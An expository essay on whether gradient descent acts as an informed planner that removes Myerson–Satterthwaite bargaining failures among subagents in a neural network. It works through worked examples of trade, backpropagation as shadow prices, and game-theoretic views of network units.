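# Does gradient descent remove bargaining problems inside a trained network?

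## The question and the bargaining theorem behind it

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, studies how parties who want different things reach agreement and how much they lose when they do not. Its best-known negative result concerns private information, which others can learn only if the party who has it reveals it. A buyer and a seller who each keep their own valuation private will sometimes fail to make a deal that would have left both better off. Some AI theorists have applied this work to a single mind, modeling a person or an artificial neural network as a coalition of subagents. These are components that each behave as if they pursued their own goal, and their negotiations determine what the whole does. If that model fits, a mind could achieve less than it otherwise might because its subagents have private information.

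Neural networks differ from markets in one respect that may undo the analogy. A training procedure called gradient descent sets every adjustable number inside a network, using whatever the network computes along the way. A decision-maker in that position would have no reason to bargain with anyone. The open question is whether gradient descent really occupies that position towards the parts of a network, and what happens in systems where it does not. (A part is any piece that one can look at separately, such as a neuron, a layer or a larger module. The word does not imply that the piece has a goal.)

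### Committees, vetoes and contracts

Economists usually describe a decision-maker by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the decision-maker always prefers the outcome with the higher number. The standard defence is that a trader could exploit anyone with circular preferences by charging a small fee for each swap around the circle. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a case that this defence misses. Someone might refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and also refuse the reverse swap, keeping whichever came first. A trader can't drain money from this person, yet no utility function over toppings describes the behaviour, because someone who was merely indifferent would be willing to switch.

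Wentworth suggested modelling the agent as a committee whose members hold vetoes. If one member likes pepperoni and another likes mushrooms, the committee accepts a change only if it makes neither worse off. When preferences over finitely many options contain no cycles, one can always place the options in a space of several dimensions so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when it lies higher along every dimension. Each dimension then serves as the utility of one committee member. Wentworth's main example was a financial market, whose traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, and he guessed that human behaviour looks similar.

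Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that capable agents would not stay in such a committee for long. His *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) reconstructs his argument with Wentworth. Suppose a market of two people, Alice and Bob, receives two offers. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would break even. Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each one pepper ahead. Soares held that agents who value resources will find some such arrangement. Wentworth replied that the pancreas and the thalamus are not going to make side deals over the body's energy supply, and that much of the world is more like them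 than like clever traders.

Wentworth later conceded most of the point. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argued that the members of a committee have an incentive to sign contracts that turn it into a single utility maximizer. In their example, Wentworth and Lorell must share a pizza. They receive a few random offers to swap it for another, and either can veto a swap. Both rank cheese last and sausage first, but they disagree about anchovy. The table gives their utilities and the chance of ending with each topping if they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings.

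| Topping | Wentworth's utility | Lorell's utility | Chance without a contract | Chance with the contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

Without a contract, Wentworth blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy and Lorell blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni, although both would like to get from mushroom to pepperoni. So they sign a contract in which each promises to stop blocking. If both promises hold for certain, the chance of anchovy falls from 9/64 to 7/64, and Wentworth's expected utility rises by 7/64 but Lorell's by only 1/64. They can make the gains equal with a random draw when they sign. If Wentworth's promise always holds and Lorell's takes effect with probability 2/3, the chance of anchovy is again 9/64.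 The only change from having no contract is then that 3/64 of probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each one's expected utility by 3/64.

Wentworth and Lorell argued that such a trick is available whenever the committee prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. A committee that has made every such contract behaves as if it had one utility function. They allowed an exception for "some kind of bargaining breakdown", and admitted that members with different beliefs about future offers might not find odds that suit them both.

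A reader replied under the post that breakdown is not rare. Contracts take resources to write, the reader argued, and even those that take none may go unsigned because, by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, rational traders with private information cannot always avoid inefficiency. In the pizza example, the contract depends on each man knowing the other's utilities exactly, since the draw at 2/3 is calculated from both columns. If Lorell alone knew how much he liked anchovy, he could exaggerate to get better odds, and Wentworth, expecting this, might refuse fair terms. The objection also applies to Soares's argument, since traders can lose gains this way without being stupid. The same reader suggested a possible solution, a contract that discloses private information only under agreed conditions, but guessed that such contracts would often take more resources to make than they were worth.

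### What Myerson and Satterthwaite proved

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a simple negotiation. A seller owns one indivisible object and values it at *c*, and a buyer values it at *v*. Each knows their own value and treats the other's as an independent random draw from a known range. A mechanism is any procedure, such as haggling, sealed bids or mediation, that determines whether the object is sold and how much money changes hands. An ideal mechanism would have four properties.

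- Efficiency: the object changes hands whenever *v* exceeds *c*, and otherwise stays put.
- Incentive compatibility: each party does best by reporting honestly, provided the other does.
- Voluntary participation: neither party, knowing their own figure, expects to lose by taking part.
- No outside subsidy: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism has all four properties when the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap and every value inside each range has some chance of occurring.

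The theorem applies to real haggling, where people can bluff, even though its second property requires honesty. The reason is an argument called the revelation principle. Suppose that some haggling procedure led to the efficient outcome, with each side bluffing as suited it. A mediator could then ask each side privately for its true figure, work out how each would have bluffed, and impose the outcome those bluffs would have produced. Neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, because the mediator already bluffs for each side in the way that suits it best. An honest mechanism can therefore reach any outcome that people can reach by bluffing, so a proof that covers honest mechanisms covers every form of bargaining.

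An incentive constraint requires that each party do best for itself by acting honestly under the rules. In a lecture on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, Myerson placed these constraints alongside limits on resources. A group can achieve less than its resources allow when its members have no reason to share what they know or to make efforts that nobody observes.

### The trade with numbers

In the standard case, which Core2Learn's textbook page *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* also uses, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The value exceeds the cost half the time, and then by 1/3 on average, so if every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. This is the first-best, the most the parties could gain without incentive constraints.

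They cannot have it because the mechanism must leave each side enough profit to make honesty worthwhile. A buyer with value *v* can pretend to have a slightly lower one, which hardly changes the chance of a trade and brings the terms meant for a less eager buyer. To remove the temptation, the mechanism must let the buyer's expected profit rise with *v* at a rate equal to the chance of trading. Under the efficient rule that chance is *v*, so the buyer's expected profit must be at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, a seller with cost *c* must expect at least (1 − *c*)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two sides together must therefore expect at least 1/3, but the trade generates only 1/6 on average. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6, which is the subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated.

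Without a subsidy, the parties have to give up some trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, whatever the rules of the bargaining, the average difference between *v* and *c* among the trades that go through must then be at least 1/2. Efficient trade has an average difference of 1/3, so it is impossible without a subsidy. Dropping the trades with the smallest gain raises the average while losing the least total gain. If the parties trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least some margin *d*, the average difference among the remaining trades is *d* + (1 − *d*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *d* = 1/4. Trade then occurs with probability 9/32 and yields an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64, or about 84% of the first-best. This is the second-best, the most that the parties can gain under the incentive constraints.

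A simple game reaches it. Buyer and seller write down prices at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the average of the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in which a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a sale at 0.50 would have given each of them 0.10. Both have behaved rationally. The seller asks for more than the cost and the buyer offers less than the value to get better terms when a trade goes through, and as a result they lose a few trades with small gains.

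Bringing in a broker does not help by itself, because a third party without information or money of its own faces the same constraints as the two traders. Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a broker who runs the exchange for profit and cannot observe *v* or *c* directly. That broker arranges a sale only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2, which cuts the average gain from trade to 1/12, half of the first-best.

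How much of this carries over to other cases depends on the private costs and values the parties might have. Core2Learn's page slightly overstates the result by describing the failure as independent of the distributions. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave a counterexample in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is then honest, voluntary and fully efficient. The failure also requires the ranges of possible costs and values to overlap. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, found that bargaining never breaks down when the gap between the ranges is wide enough, regardless of who owns the object or has more bargaining power. They also found that partners who each own a share can often trade efficiently even when the ranges overlap, if their bargaining power is equal. But they cite much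 recent empirical work in which negotiations fail systematically, and they consider a model with private information a better fit for such settings.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the second-best secures at least half of the first-best gain for any two distributions, as long as the draws are independent. Earlier work had only placed the worst case between 32% and 74%. The bound of one half can't be improved, because they also constructed distributions for which the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 1/2. The uniform case, at 84%, is therefore fairly mild, and a pair of subagents with other distributions could lose much more than 16% of the gain.

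### The informed planner

All of these losses come from the requirement that the parties be willing to tell the truth and take part. An informed planner can use everything the parties know and sets what each of them does. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the planner transfers the object. Over many trades, the planner achieves the full average gain of 1/6.

The planner can see both figures and can compel the parties to take part, and either power alone would solve this problem. Someone who could see both figures but could not compel anyone would name a price of 0.50, and both parties would accept it. Someone who could compel the parties to take part but could not see their figures would also succeed. Myerson and Satterthwaite recall an earlier result by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who designed efficient mechanisms in which participants report honestly and no subsidy is needed, though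 some participants may expect to lose and would stay away if they could. For a neural network, this means asking separately whether the training procedure has access to what a part computes and whether the part can refuse an adjustment. A part that could withhold information but could not opt out would not be in the position of Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders, who can do both.

### How gradient descent adjusts a network

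A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of the pixels in an image, combines them with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and produces more numbers. Training means finding good values for the parameters. The developer first chooses a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is on a given example. Many systems compute a single loss from the whole network's output and use its gradient to train every part.

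The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter. The entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly and everything else stayed the same. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new value = old value − (step size × gradient entry)

The training program then recomputes the gradient and repeats the process, often millions of times. In practice it estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

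Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward sweep, by applying the chain rule of calculus from the loss back to the input. Changing the parameters one at a time to measure their effects would take far too long. For example, a network might have two parts in a row. The first multiplies the input *x* = 2 by its parameter *a* = 0.5 and passes on the result, *h* = 1. The second multiplies *h* by its parameter *b* = 3, so the output is 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4.

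Backpropagation starts at the output, where the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 per unit. The rate is −4 × *h* = −4 per unit of *b*, −4 × *b* = −12 per unit of the intermediate value *h*, and −12 × *x* = −24 per unit of *a*. The rates for *a* and *b* are both negative, so raising either parameter would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.74 and *b* from 3 to 3.04. The output becomes about 4.5 and the loss drops from 4 to about 0.25.

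The program reads the value of *h* directly from the computer's memory, so it doesn't need the first part to report what it contributed. The figure of −12 acts like a price between two firms, in that it shows how much an extra unit of *h* is worth later in the computation, but no one has negotiated it.

### Two views of a trained network

The planner view holds that gradient descent acts as an informed planner for the parts of a network. Imagine a network in which a seller module works out *c*, a buyer module works out *v*, and the loss falls by *v* − *c* whenever the network makes the trade. An adjustment that makes the modules trade when *c* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.6 lowers the loss, so gradient descent favours it, whichever module would have done better in a negotiation. Wentworth and Lorell briefly raised a similar idea. The subagents in their model think ahead when they sign contracts but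 not when they trade, an odd combination that they noted would make sense if a designer, or perhaps evolution or SGD, had optimized the preferences beforehand. In that case the contract comes from outside and the subagents never have to negotiate it. They did not develop the remark. It has a limitation, because a gradient gives only the slope of the loss at the network's current settings. Gradient descent can therefore have access to every part of the network and still lack information about where the best arrangement lies.

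On the bargainer view, learned parts with partly separate credit behave like self-interested bargainers. Credit is the share of a good or bad result that the training procedure attributes to a part when adjusting it. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher whose theory of coalitional agency treats an agent as a set of cooperating and competing subagents, explains why merging subagents is harder than it looks. From a "god's-eye perspective" one can choose weights for the members' utilities, add them up and maximize the total, but the members generally learn one another's utilities by asking, and the answers may be lies. Ngo argues that subagents who cannot verify one another's honesty would do better to agree on a procedure that is in each one's interest to follow, as when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a slice. This argument applies to a trained network only if some of its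 parts have acquired goals, and if training has left those parts with something to hide and something to gain by hiding it.

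## Working out what a single loss pays each part

Whether a part of a network could gain anything by bargaining depends on what training rewards it for. One can work that out before studying how the part behaves, by choosing the parts and writing down the quantity that training adjusts each part's parameters to improve.

If a single loss trains the whole network, it doesn't matter whether we divide the network into thousands of neurons or two large modules, because regrouping the gradient's entries doesn't change them. The division matters when some parameters learn from a different signal, and it then makes sense to draw the boundaries between parts where the signal changes.

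### One payoff for every part

In economics, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each that depends on what all of them do. Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, remarked that any neural network fits this description. The players are the units (individual artificial neurons). A unit's action is its choice of weights, the parameters on its incoming connections, and its payoff is the loss, where lower is better. Like "part", the word "player" doesn't imply that the unit has a goal.

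Balduzzi writes a separate loss for each unit only to track whose weights are varying, and all of these losses equal the loss of the whole network. The units therefore play a game of common interest, in which an action that helps one player helps every other player by the same amount. The seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model bluffs to get more money out of the buyer, but in a game of common interest nobody gains from such a transfer.

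The trade between a buyer module and a seller module shows how much the payoff matters. The modules start where the rational hagglers ended up earlier, with a seller's cost of 0.4, a buyer's value of 0.6, an ask of 0.52 and an offer of 0.48. The trade goes through with probability 0.5 + (offer − ask), which is 0.46 here, because an all-or-nothing rule would give gradient descent no slope to follow. If the single loss is minus the expected gain from trade, raising the ask reduces the expected gain at a rate of 0.2, and raising the offer increases it at the same rate. Gradient descent therefore lowers the ask and raises the offer until the trade is certain. The price doesn't affect the loss, because the amount the buyer module pays equals the amount the seller module receives.

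Now suppose that training adjusts each module to raise its own profit, and that the sale price is halfway between the ask and the offer. A higher ask brings the seller half of each extra unit when a trade happens, worth 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23, but loses the seller a profit of 0.10 on each trade it prevents. The net effect is +0.13, so training raises the ask and, by the same arithmetic, lowers the offer. The modules settle at an ask of 0.65 and an offer of 0.35, where the trade goes through 20% of the time and the expected gain is 0.04 out of a possible 0.20. The two cases use the same modules and algorithm and differ only in the payoffs.

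Economists call a game a potential game when one function of everyone's actions, the potential, rises whenever a player makes a profitable change. Under a single loss, minus the loss is a potential. Players can also have a potential without having the same payoff. *Neural networks and games* (Neary, 2026) gives an example from the Hopfield network, an early model of memory. Each neuron has a state of +1 or −1 and, when its turn comes, takes the sign of a weighted sum of its neighbours' states plus a constant. Neary treats the neurons as players whose payoff is their own state multiplied by that sum. The payoffs differ from neuron to neuron, but every profitable switch raises the same function, which is the negative of what physicists call the network's energy. The network's stable states are the game's Nash equilibria, combinations of actions from which no player can gain by changing only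 their own action.

If each player has finitely many actions, a potential guarantees that players who keep making profitable changes one at a time eventually settle, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. The buyer and seller modules that train on their own profits also have a potential, and it leads them to the ask of 0.65 and the offer of 0.35. A single loss does better in that example because the potential is then the quantity the developer cares about.

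A network can also be given payoffs that have no potential. *The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria* (2024) treats whole layers as players who choose their outputs. Each layer minimizes a term of its own plus half the squared distance between its output and the previous layer's output after weighting and shifting. The network's long-run outputs are exactly the Nash equilibria of this game. With three or more layers, though, the layers' best responses to one another cycle in some networks, and no single function can track a cycle. This result doesn't conflict with Balduzzi's, since the actions in his game are weights and the payoffs come from the training loss. But it means that we learn little about the incentives of a network's parts from a game that describes the network, unless the game's payoffs are the ones that training uses.

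### Shadow prices from the chain rule

Parts that share a payoff still need different training signals, because each affects the loss differently. Backpropagation supplies these signals by computing the shadow price of each intermediate value, which is the rate at which the loss falls as that value rises. For a value *h* and loss *L*, the shadow price is −∂*L*/∂*h*.

The backward sweep computes all the prices by repeating one rule:

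price of an input = price of the output × rate at which the output rises with the input

If several later parts read the same value, its price is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. A part's parameters then follow from the price of what the part produces:

slope for a parameter = price of the part's output × rate at which that output rises with the parameter

In a chain of two modules, module A computes *h* = *a·x* and module B computes *y* = *b·h*. The loss is *L* = ½(*y* − *t*)², where *t* is the right answer. Let *x* = 1, *t* = 6, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The chain then outputs 2, so the loss is ½ × 4² = 8. Raising *y* lowers the loss at a rate of 6 − 2 = 4. Module B doubles its input, so raising *h* lowers the loss at a rate of 2 × 4 = 8. Gradient descent with a learning rate (step size) of 0.05 raises *a* by 0.05 × 8 and *b* by 0.05 × 4. The table shows the chain before and after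 this step.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Before the step | After the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | | 1 | 1.4 |
| *b* | | 2 | 2.2 |
| *h* | *a* × *x* | 1 | 1.4 |
| *y* | *b* × *h* | 2 | 3.08 |
| Loss | ½(*y* − 6)² | 8 | 4.26 |
| Price of *y* | 6 − *y* | 4 | 2.92 |
| Price of *h* | *b* × price of *y* | 8 | 6.42 |
| Slope for *a* | *x* × price of *h* | 8 | 6.42 |
| Slope for *b* | *h* × price of *y* | 4 | 4.09 |

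Module A never receives the right answer or the value of *b*. Besides its own input, its update needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to *h*, which is 8. That gradient already includes both the size of the error and the effect of an extra unit of *h* on module B's output.

### The same sums in a supply chain

Wentworth found this calculation in the theory of competitive markets. His *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* (2018) describes three firms that turn natural gas into plastic containers. One makes ethylene from the gas, another makes polyethylene from the ethylene, and the last moulds the polyethylene into tupperware. He gave them deliberately odd production formulas. From *x* units of gas come √*x* units of ethylene, from *e* units of ethylene come 1 − 1/(*e* + 1) units of polyethylene, and from *p* units of polyethylene come ln *p* units of tupperware. (The last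 formula produces negative amounts of tupperware, which doesn't affect the calculus.)

The tupperware firm earns the most when one more unit of polyethylene adds as much revenue as it costs. The price of polyethylene must therefore equal the price of tupperware times the extra tupperware made per extra unit of polyethylene, which is the chain rule again. If the chain starts with one unit of gas, it produces one unit of ethylene and half a unit of polyethylene. With all prices measured in tupperware, a unit of polyethylene is worth 1/0.5 = 2, a unit of ethylene is worth 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, and a unit of gas is worth 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. Backpropagation through a three-line program with the same formulas produces the same numbers.

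*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) extends the idea from a single chain to markets with many goods. Once the pattern of trades is fixed, one can compute the prices by backpropagating the consumers' bids through it. Each producer must still estimate what its output will sell for, which makes sense only if prices are fairly stable. Training a network by backpropagation requires no such estimate, because it starts from the loss the network has just produced.

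The firms can also reproduce the adjustment of the parameters. Suppose a firm takes in a quantity *q* and turns out *f*(*q*, θ), where θ is a parameter such as the setting of its machines. At posted prices, its profit is

profit = output price × *f*(*q*, θ) − input price × *q*

If θ rises slightly while the prices and *q* stay fixed, the cost of the input doesn't change, so the profit changes at a rate equal to the output price times ∂*f*/∂θ. If the posted prices are the shadow prices, this product is also, by the chain rule, the rate at which the loss falls. So if every firm then changes its parameter in proportion to the effect on its own profit, the firms together carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the single loss.

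In the two-module chain, module A earns 8 × *a·x* from selling *h*, so its profit rises by 8 per unit of *a*. Module B earns 4 × *b·h*, so its profit rises by 4 per unit of *b*. These rates are the slopes in the table. Each module buys its input for 8 and sells its output for 8, so both break even, but the update depends only on how fast each module's profit changes with its weight.

Balduzzi, Vanchinathan and Buhmann (2015), in *Kickback cuts Backprop's red-tape*, had already proved a version of this for rectifiers, units that output zero when the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. They gave each unit its own loss, equal to its output multiplied by its backpropagated error signal. That signal is the shadow price with the sign reversed. Gradient descent on this loss changes the unit's weights exactly as backpropagation does. The parts can therefore have separate payoffs and still fit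 the planner view, provided that the prices come from the common loss.

Balduzzi and his co-authors also tried error signals that take less computation. Their Kickback algorithm multiplies the error at the network's output by a unit's influence on the next layer and leaves out all later layers. In networks with three hidden layers, it matched backpropagation on two robotics datasets. They proved that small Kickback steps reduce the error if every unit's total influence on the next layer is positive. A longer chain shows why some such condition is necessary. If a third module multiplies *b·h* by −1, the output becomes −2 and increasing *h* makes the error worse, so the correct signal for *h* is −16. Kickback multiplies the output's signal of 8 by module B's 2 and gets +16, which moves *a* the wrong way. A module that follows its signal exactly can therefore make the whole network worse, because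 the signal is wrong.

"Price" doesn't always mean a gradient in this literature. In *On the Equivalence of Neural and Production Networks*, Gernhardt and Persson (2021) showed that certain profit-maximizing producers compute the same formula as an artificial neuron, but in their model a producer's input prices are the numbers that flow forward into the neuron. They argued that if producers and consumers adjust to local conditions, market prices also carry enough information back for the whole economy to learn. Their argument is about economies, and it doesn't show that a network's activations are offers its parts have chosen.

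### Where the market comparison stops

Wentworth's supply chain assumes that each firm is too small to affect prices and takes them as given, which is not true in many real markets. Module A is the only supplier of *h*, and the amount it supplies affects the price. With *b* fixed at 2, the price of *h* is 12 − 4*h*, which is 8 when *h* = 1 and zero when *h* = 3, where the network's output is right. A monopolist who knew this would maximize its revenue, (12 − 4*h*) × *h*, by stopping at *h* = 1.5 and collecting 9. The output would then be 3 and the loss would stay at 4.5.

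If gradient descent adjusts only *a* in small steps, it keeps moving *h* towards 3, where module A's revenue is zero. The update for *a* is the price times *x*, with no term for the effect of *a* on the price, so it ignores that module A could raise the price by producing less. Module A can't raise the price directly either, because the training program computes it from the loss. A network trained this way satisfies the price-taking assumption even where a part has no competitors.

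Backpropagation also avoids a difficulty with goods that several parties use at once. Two modules that read the same value both get all of it, as two households both benefit from one street lamp, whereas two firms that buy from the same supply of ethylene must divide it. Shared goods like the lamp are hard to finance in an economy because each household can understate what the lamp is worth to it and leave the other to pay. Backpropagation computes what the value is worth to each module and adds up the amounts, without relying on the modules to report them.

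Parts also keep no wealth. The prices of 4 and 8 apply for one step, and the program then replaces them with 2.92 and 6.42. Module A can't save its revenue from a good step and spend it later on influence. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also showed that a market can carry out the same forward computation as a neural network. But that market's agents learn through payments that change their wealth, so a network trained by backpropagation is not that kind of market.

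The equivalence with profit-seeking firms holds only for small steps. With a step size of 0.05, the predicted fall in loss from the slopes is 0.05 × (8² + 4²) = 4, and the actual fall is 3.74. With a step size of 0.5, *a* jumps to 5 and *b* jumps to 4. Module A's jump alone would give an output of 10 and leave the loss at 8. Module B's alone would give an output of 4 and cut the loss to 2. Together they give an output of 20 and a loss of 98. Gradient descent calculates each update as if the other parameter stayed fixed, so large simultaneous steps can overshoot even though the modules' interests don't conflict. A smaller step size fixes this without changing the payoffs.

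### What equilibrium proves about the loss

Training may eventually reach a critical point, a setting of the parameters where every entry of the gradient is zero. This can be the best setting overall, one that is only better than its neighbours (a local minimum), or a saddle, where the loss still falls in some directions. *Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) shows how these points relate to the equilibria of a game.

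In Schuurmans and Zinkevich's game, a player at each unit chooses that unit's incoming weights, and all of these players have the same payoff. Other players replace the curved functions in the network with straight lines that never rise above the curves. One draws a line under the loss for each training example, and the others do the same for the activation functions, which turn each unit's weighted sum into its output. When these added players respond as well as they can, their lines touch the curves at the network's current values. The weight-choosing players' common payoff then equals minus the loss, and its slope equals minus the gradient. Schuurmans and Zinkevich noted that computing the added players' best responses is the same work as backpropagation.

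They proved that a set of weights, together with those best responses, forms a Nash equilibrium in this game exactly when it is a critical point of the training problem. If the weights have limits, an equilibrium can also lie on the boundary, where the slope pushes only outwards. The match is exact because, while the straight lines stay fixed, the payoff changes linearly as any one player changes its weights, so if the slope is zero, no change of any size helps. With the true curves, a large change by a single player might still lower the loss. Equilibrium in this game therefore shows only that the slopes are zero.

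For networks with a single layer and a suitable loss, Schuurmans and Zinkevich proved the much stronger result that the equilibria of a simpler game are exactly the best possible weights. The loss in that case is convex, meaning that the average of two sets of weights never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. The loss of the two-module chain isn't convex. It is zero at *a* = 1, *b* = 6 and at *a* = 6, *b* = 1, but halfway between them, at *a* = *b* = 3.5, the output is 12.25 and the loss is about 19.5. The loss is convex in *a* when *b* is fixed and in *b* when *a* is fixed, but not in both together. Balduzzi proved the same about the units of any network without activation functions, where the loss is convex in each unit's own weights but not in all the weights at once.

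With rectifiers, the loss is no longer convex in a unit's weights, because the weights can switch the unit off. Balduzzi therefore counted a unit as a player only on the examples where it is active, since its loss is convex on those examples. An inactive unit outputs zero, gets no error signal and doesn't change its weights. He then measured each unit's regret, which is how much worse it did over its active examples than the best fixed weights would have done in hindsight. If the units' regrets shrink towards zero, the network converges to a critical point, and the regrets determine how fast.

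A unit that is never active has no regret. Balduzzi noted that players might seem able to exploit this loophole, but answered that units don't control when they are inactive. Some rectifiers do become permanently inactive during training, and training then stops adjusting them. A unit gains nothing by this, because its payoff is still the loss of the whole network.

Neither proof shows that training finds good weights when the loss isn't convex. Balduzzi left the conditions for reaching even a local minimum to future work. Schuurmans and Zinkevich thought an equilibrium would almost certainly be a local minimum rather than a saddle, but they didn't expect their players to converge on the best joint choice of weights. A critical point can be poor. In the chain, for example, when *a* and *b* are both zero, changing only one of them can't lower the loss. Balduzzi's theorem covers networks of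 rectifiers, including those with max-pooling (which passes on only the largest of several values), while Schuurmans and Zinkevich's theory requires smooth activation functions and covers rectifiers only through smooth approximations.

Schuurmans and Zinkevich's experiments were more encouraging than their theorems. Each unit's player learned by regret matching, a game theory rule that favours the choices the player most regrets not having made. On a standard dataset of handwritten digits, this trained networks at a speed competitive with the best of the usual methods they tried and made fewer errors on new images. In one network it also set between 26% and 63% of each layer's parameters to zero. Players with a common payoff, each following a simple learning rule, were enough to train these fairly small networks. Schuurmans and Zinkevich also cited a proof that even approximately training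 deep networks is computationally hard in the worst case. That difficulty would remain even if a planner could see the whole network, or if every part were perfectly honest.

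## Checking whether a part can hold back information

Parts that share a payoff have no reason to bluff. When the payoffs inside a system are hard to work out, one can still check whether its parts are able to bluff. The traders in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem have a reason to bluff and are able to, because nobody can read their valuations or force them to take part. The theorem assumes that each party has private information, chooses its own report, can walk away, and gets no money from outside. Each of these assumptions may or may not hold while gradient descent is adjusting a network.

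### The theorem's assumptions during training

In the trade, the buyer module computes *v*, the seller module computes *c*, and neither receives the other's number. The training program keeps both numbers in memory because the backward pass needs them, so the procedure that adjusts the modules can use both.

A module could still leave its number out of its output. Suppose the buyer module sends *w* × *v* and the seller module sends *u* × *c*, where *w* and *u* are parameters, and the network trades with probability 0.5 + *wv* − *uc*. If *w* and *u* are both zero, both outputs are always zero. The network then trades at random half the time, and the average gain is zero because the good and bad trades cancel out.

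The slope of the expected gain with respect to *w* is (*v* − *c*) × *v*. This slope is +0.12 when *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, and −0.08 when the two numbers are swapped. Its average over all possible trades is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, so gradient descent raises *w* and the buyer module starts to send its value. The slope for *u* has the same average. When both parameters reach 0.5, the average gain is 1/12, half of the first-best gain of 1/6. If the network clips the probability to between 0 and 1, larger parameters bring the gain arbitrarily close to 1/6.

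The module's silence could not keep *v* hidden, because training adjusts the parameter that kept the module silent. The silence can last if the gradient for that parameter is zero, as it is for a permanently inactive rectifier, but then a better offer would not bring the information out.

The example also shows that gradient descent controls the reports. It sets *w*, which turns the buyer's value into a report, as well as the parameters that turn reports into a trade. A mechanism designer sets only the rules that turn reports into outcomes. The traders then decide how to report, so the designer has to elicit what they know by making honesty their best choice. Gradient descent can use a part's information without such an incentive. The reports don't even have to be honest in the ordinary sense, since a module could send five times its value, or the value with its sign reversed, and the network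 would do equally well if the later parameters matched.

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) describes a problem that ordinarily arises when the head of a firm coordinates several independent subunits. The head's decision depends on what the managers report, so a manager may help the subunit by sending false information. The familiar remedy is to pay a wage only to managers who do the right thing. But the head would then have to know every decision the managers made and what the best decisions would have been, which Groves considered unreasonable in a complex organization. In training, every decision is available because the program computes it, but the best decisions are still unknown, as they are in the firm.

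Traders can also walk away, but the program changes the parameters of a part of a network even if this leaves the part with no influence. If the buyer module's number were unrelated to the object's value, training would shrink *w* towards zero.

The last assumption, that there is no outside subsidy, matters because traders report honestly only if they expect more total profit than efficient trade generates, and a subsidy would have to cover the difference. Training needs no subsidy because it doesn't pay parts for honest reports. The shadow prices from backpropagation guide the adjustments, but no part receives them as payment.

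Lifting any one of these four restrictions would be enough for people, and during ordinary training none of them restricts the optimizer. This conclusion holds only if the program can compute how the loss responds to the parameters that produce a part's reports. If a system sends questions to another company's language model over the internet, the program receives only the answers. It can't read the model's intermediate values or change its parameters, so the model can hold back information from the program much as a trader can.

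### One payoff and scattered information

After training, the modules are fixed and each works from the inputs it receives, which for the buyer module still don't include *c*. Economists call this a team problem, in which members share one payoff but have different information. Marschak (1955) introduced the team in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as "a particularly simple form of organization". He developed the theory with Roy Radner, and their book *Economic Theory of Teams* appeared in 1972. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) places the subject between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory.

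*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) gives the general form of the team problem. Some facts are unknown in advance, but everyone agrees on how likely the possibilities are. Each member will learn some of the facts and then make a decision. The problem is to choose beforehand a rule for each member that turns what they learn into a decision, so that the rules together give the best expected result. Arrow also requires "informational feasibility", which means that no decision may depend on information its maker doesn't have.

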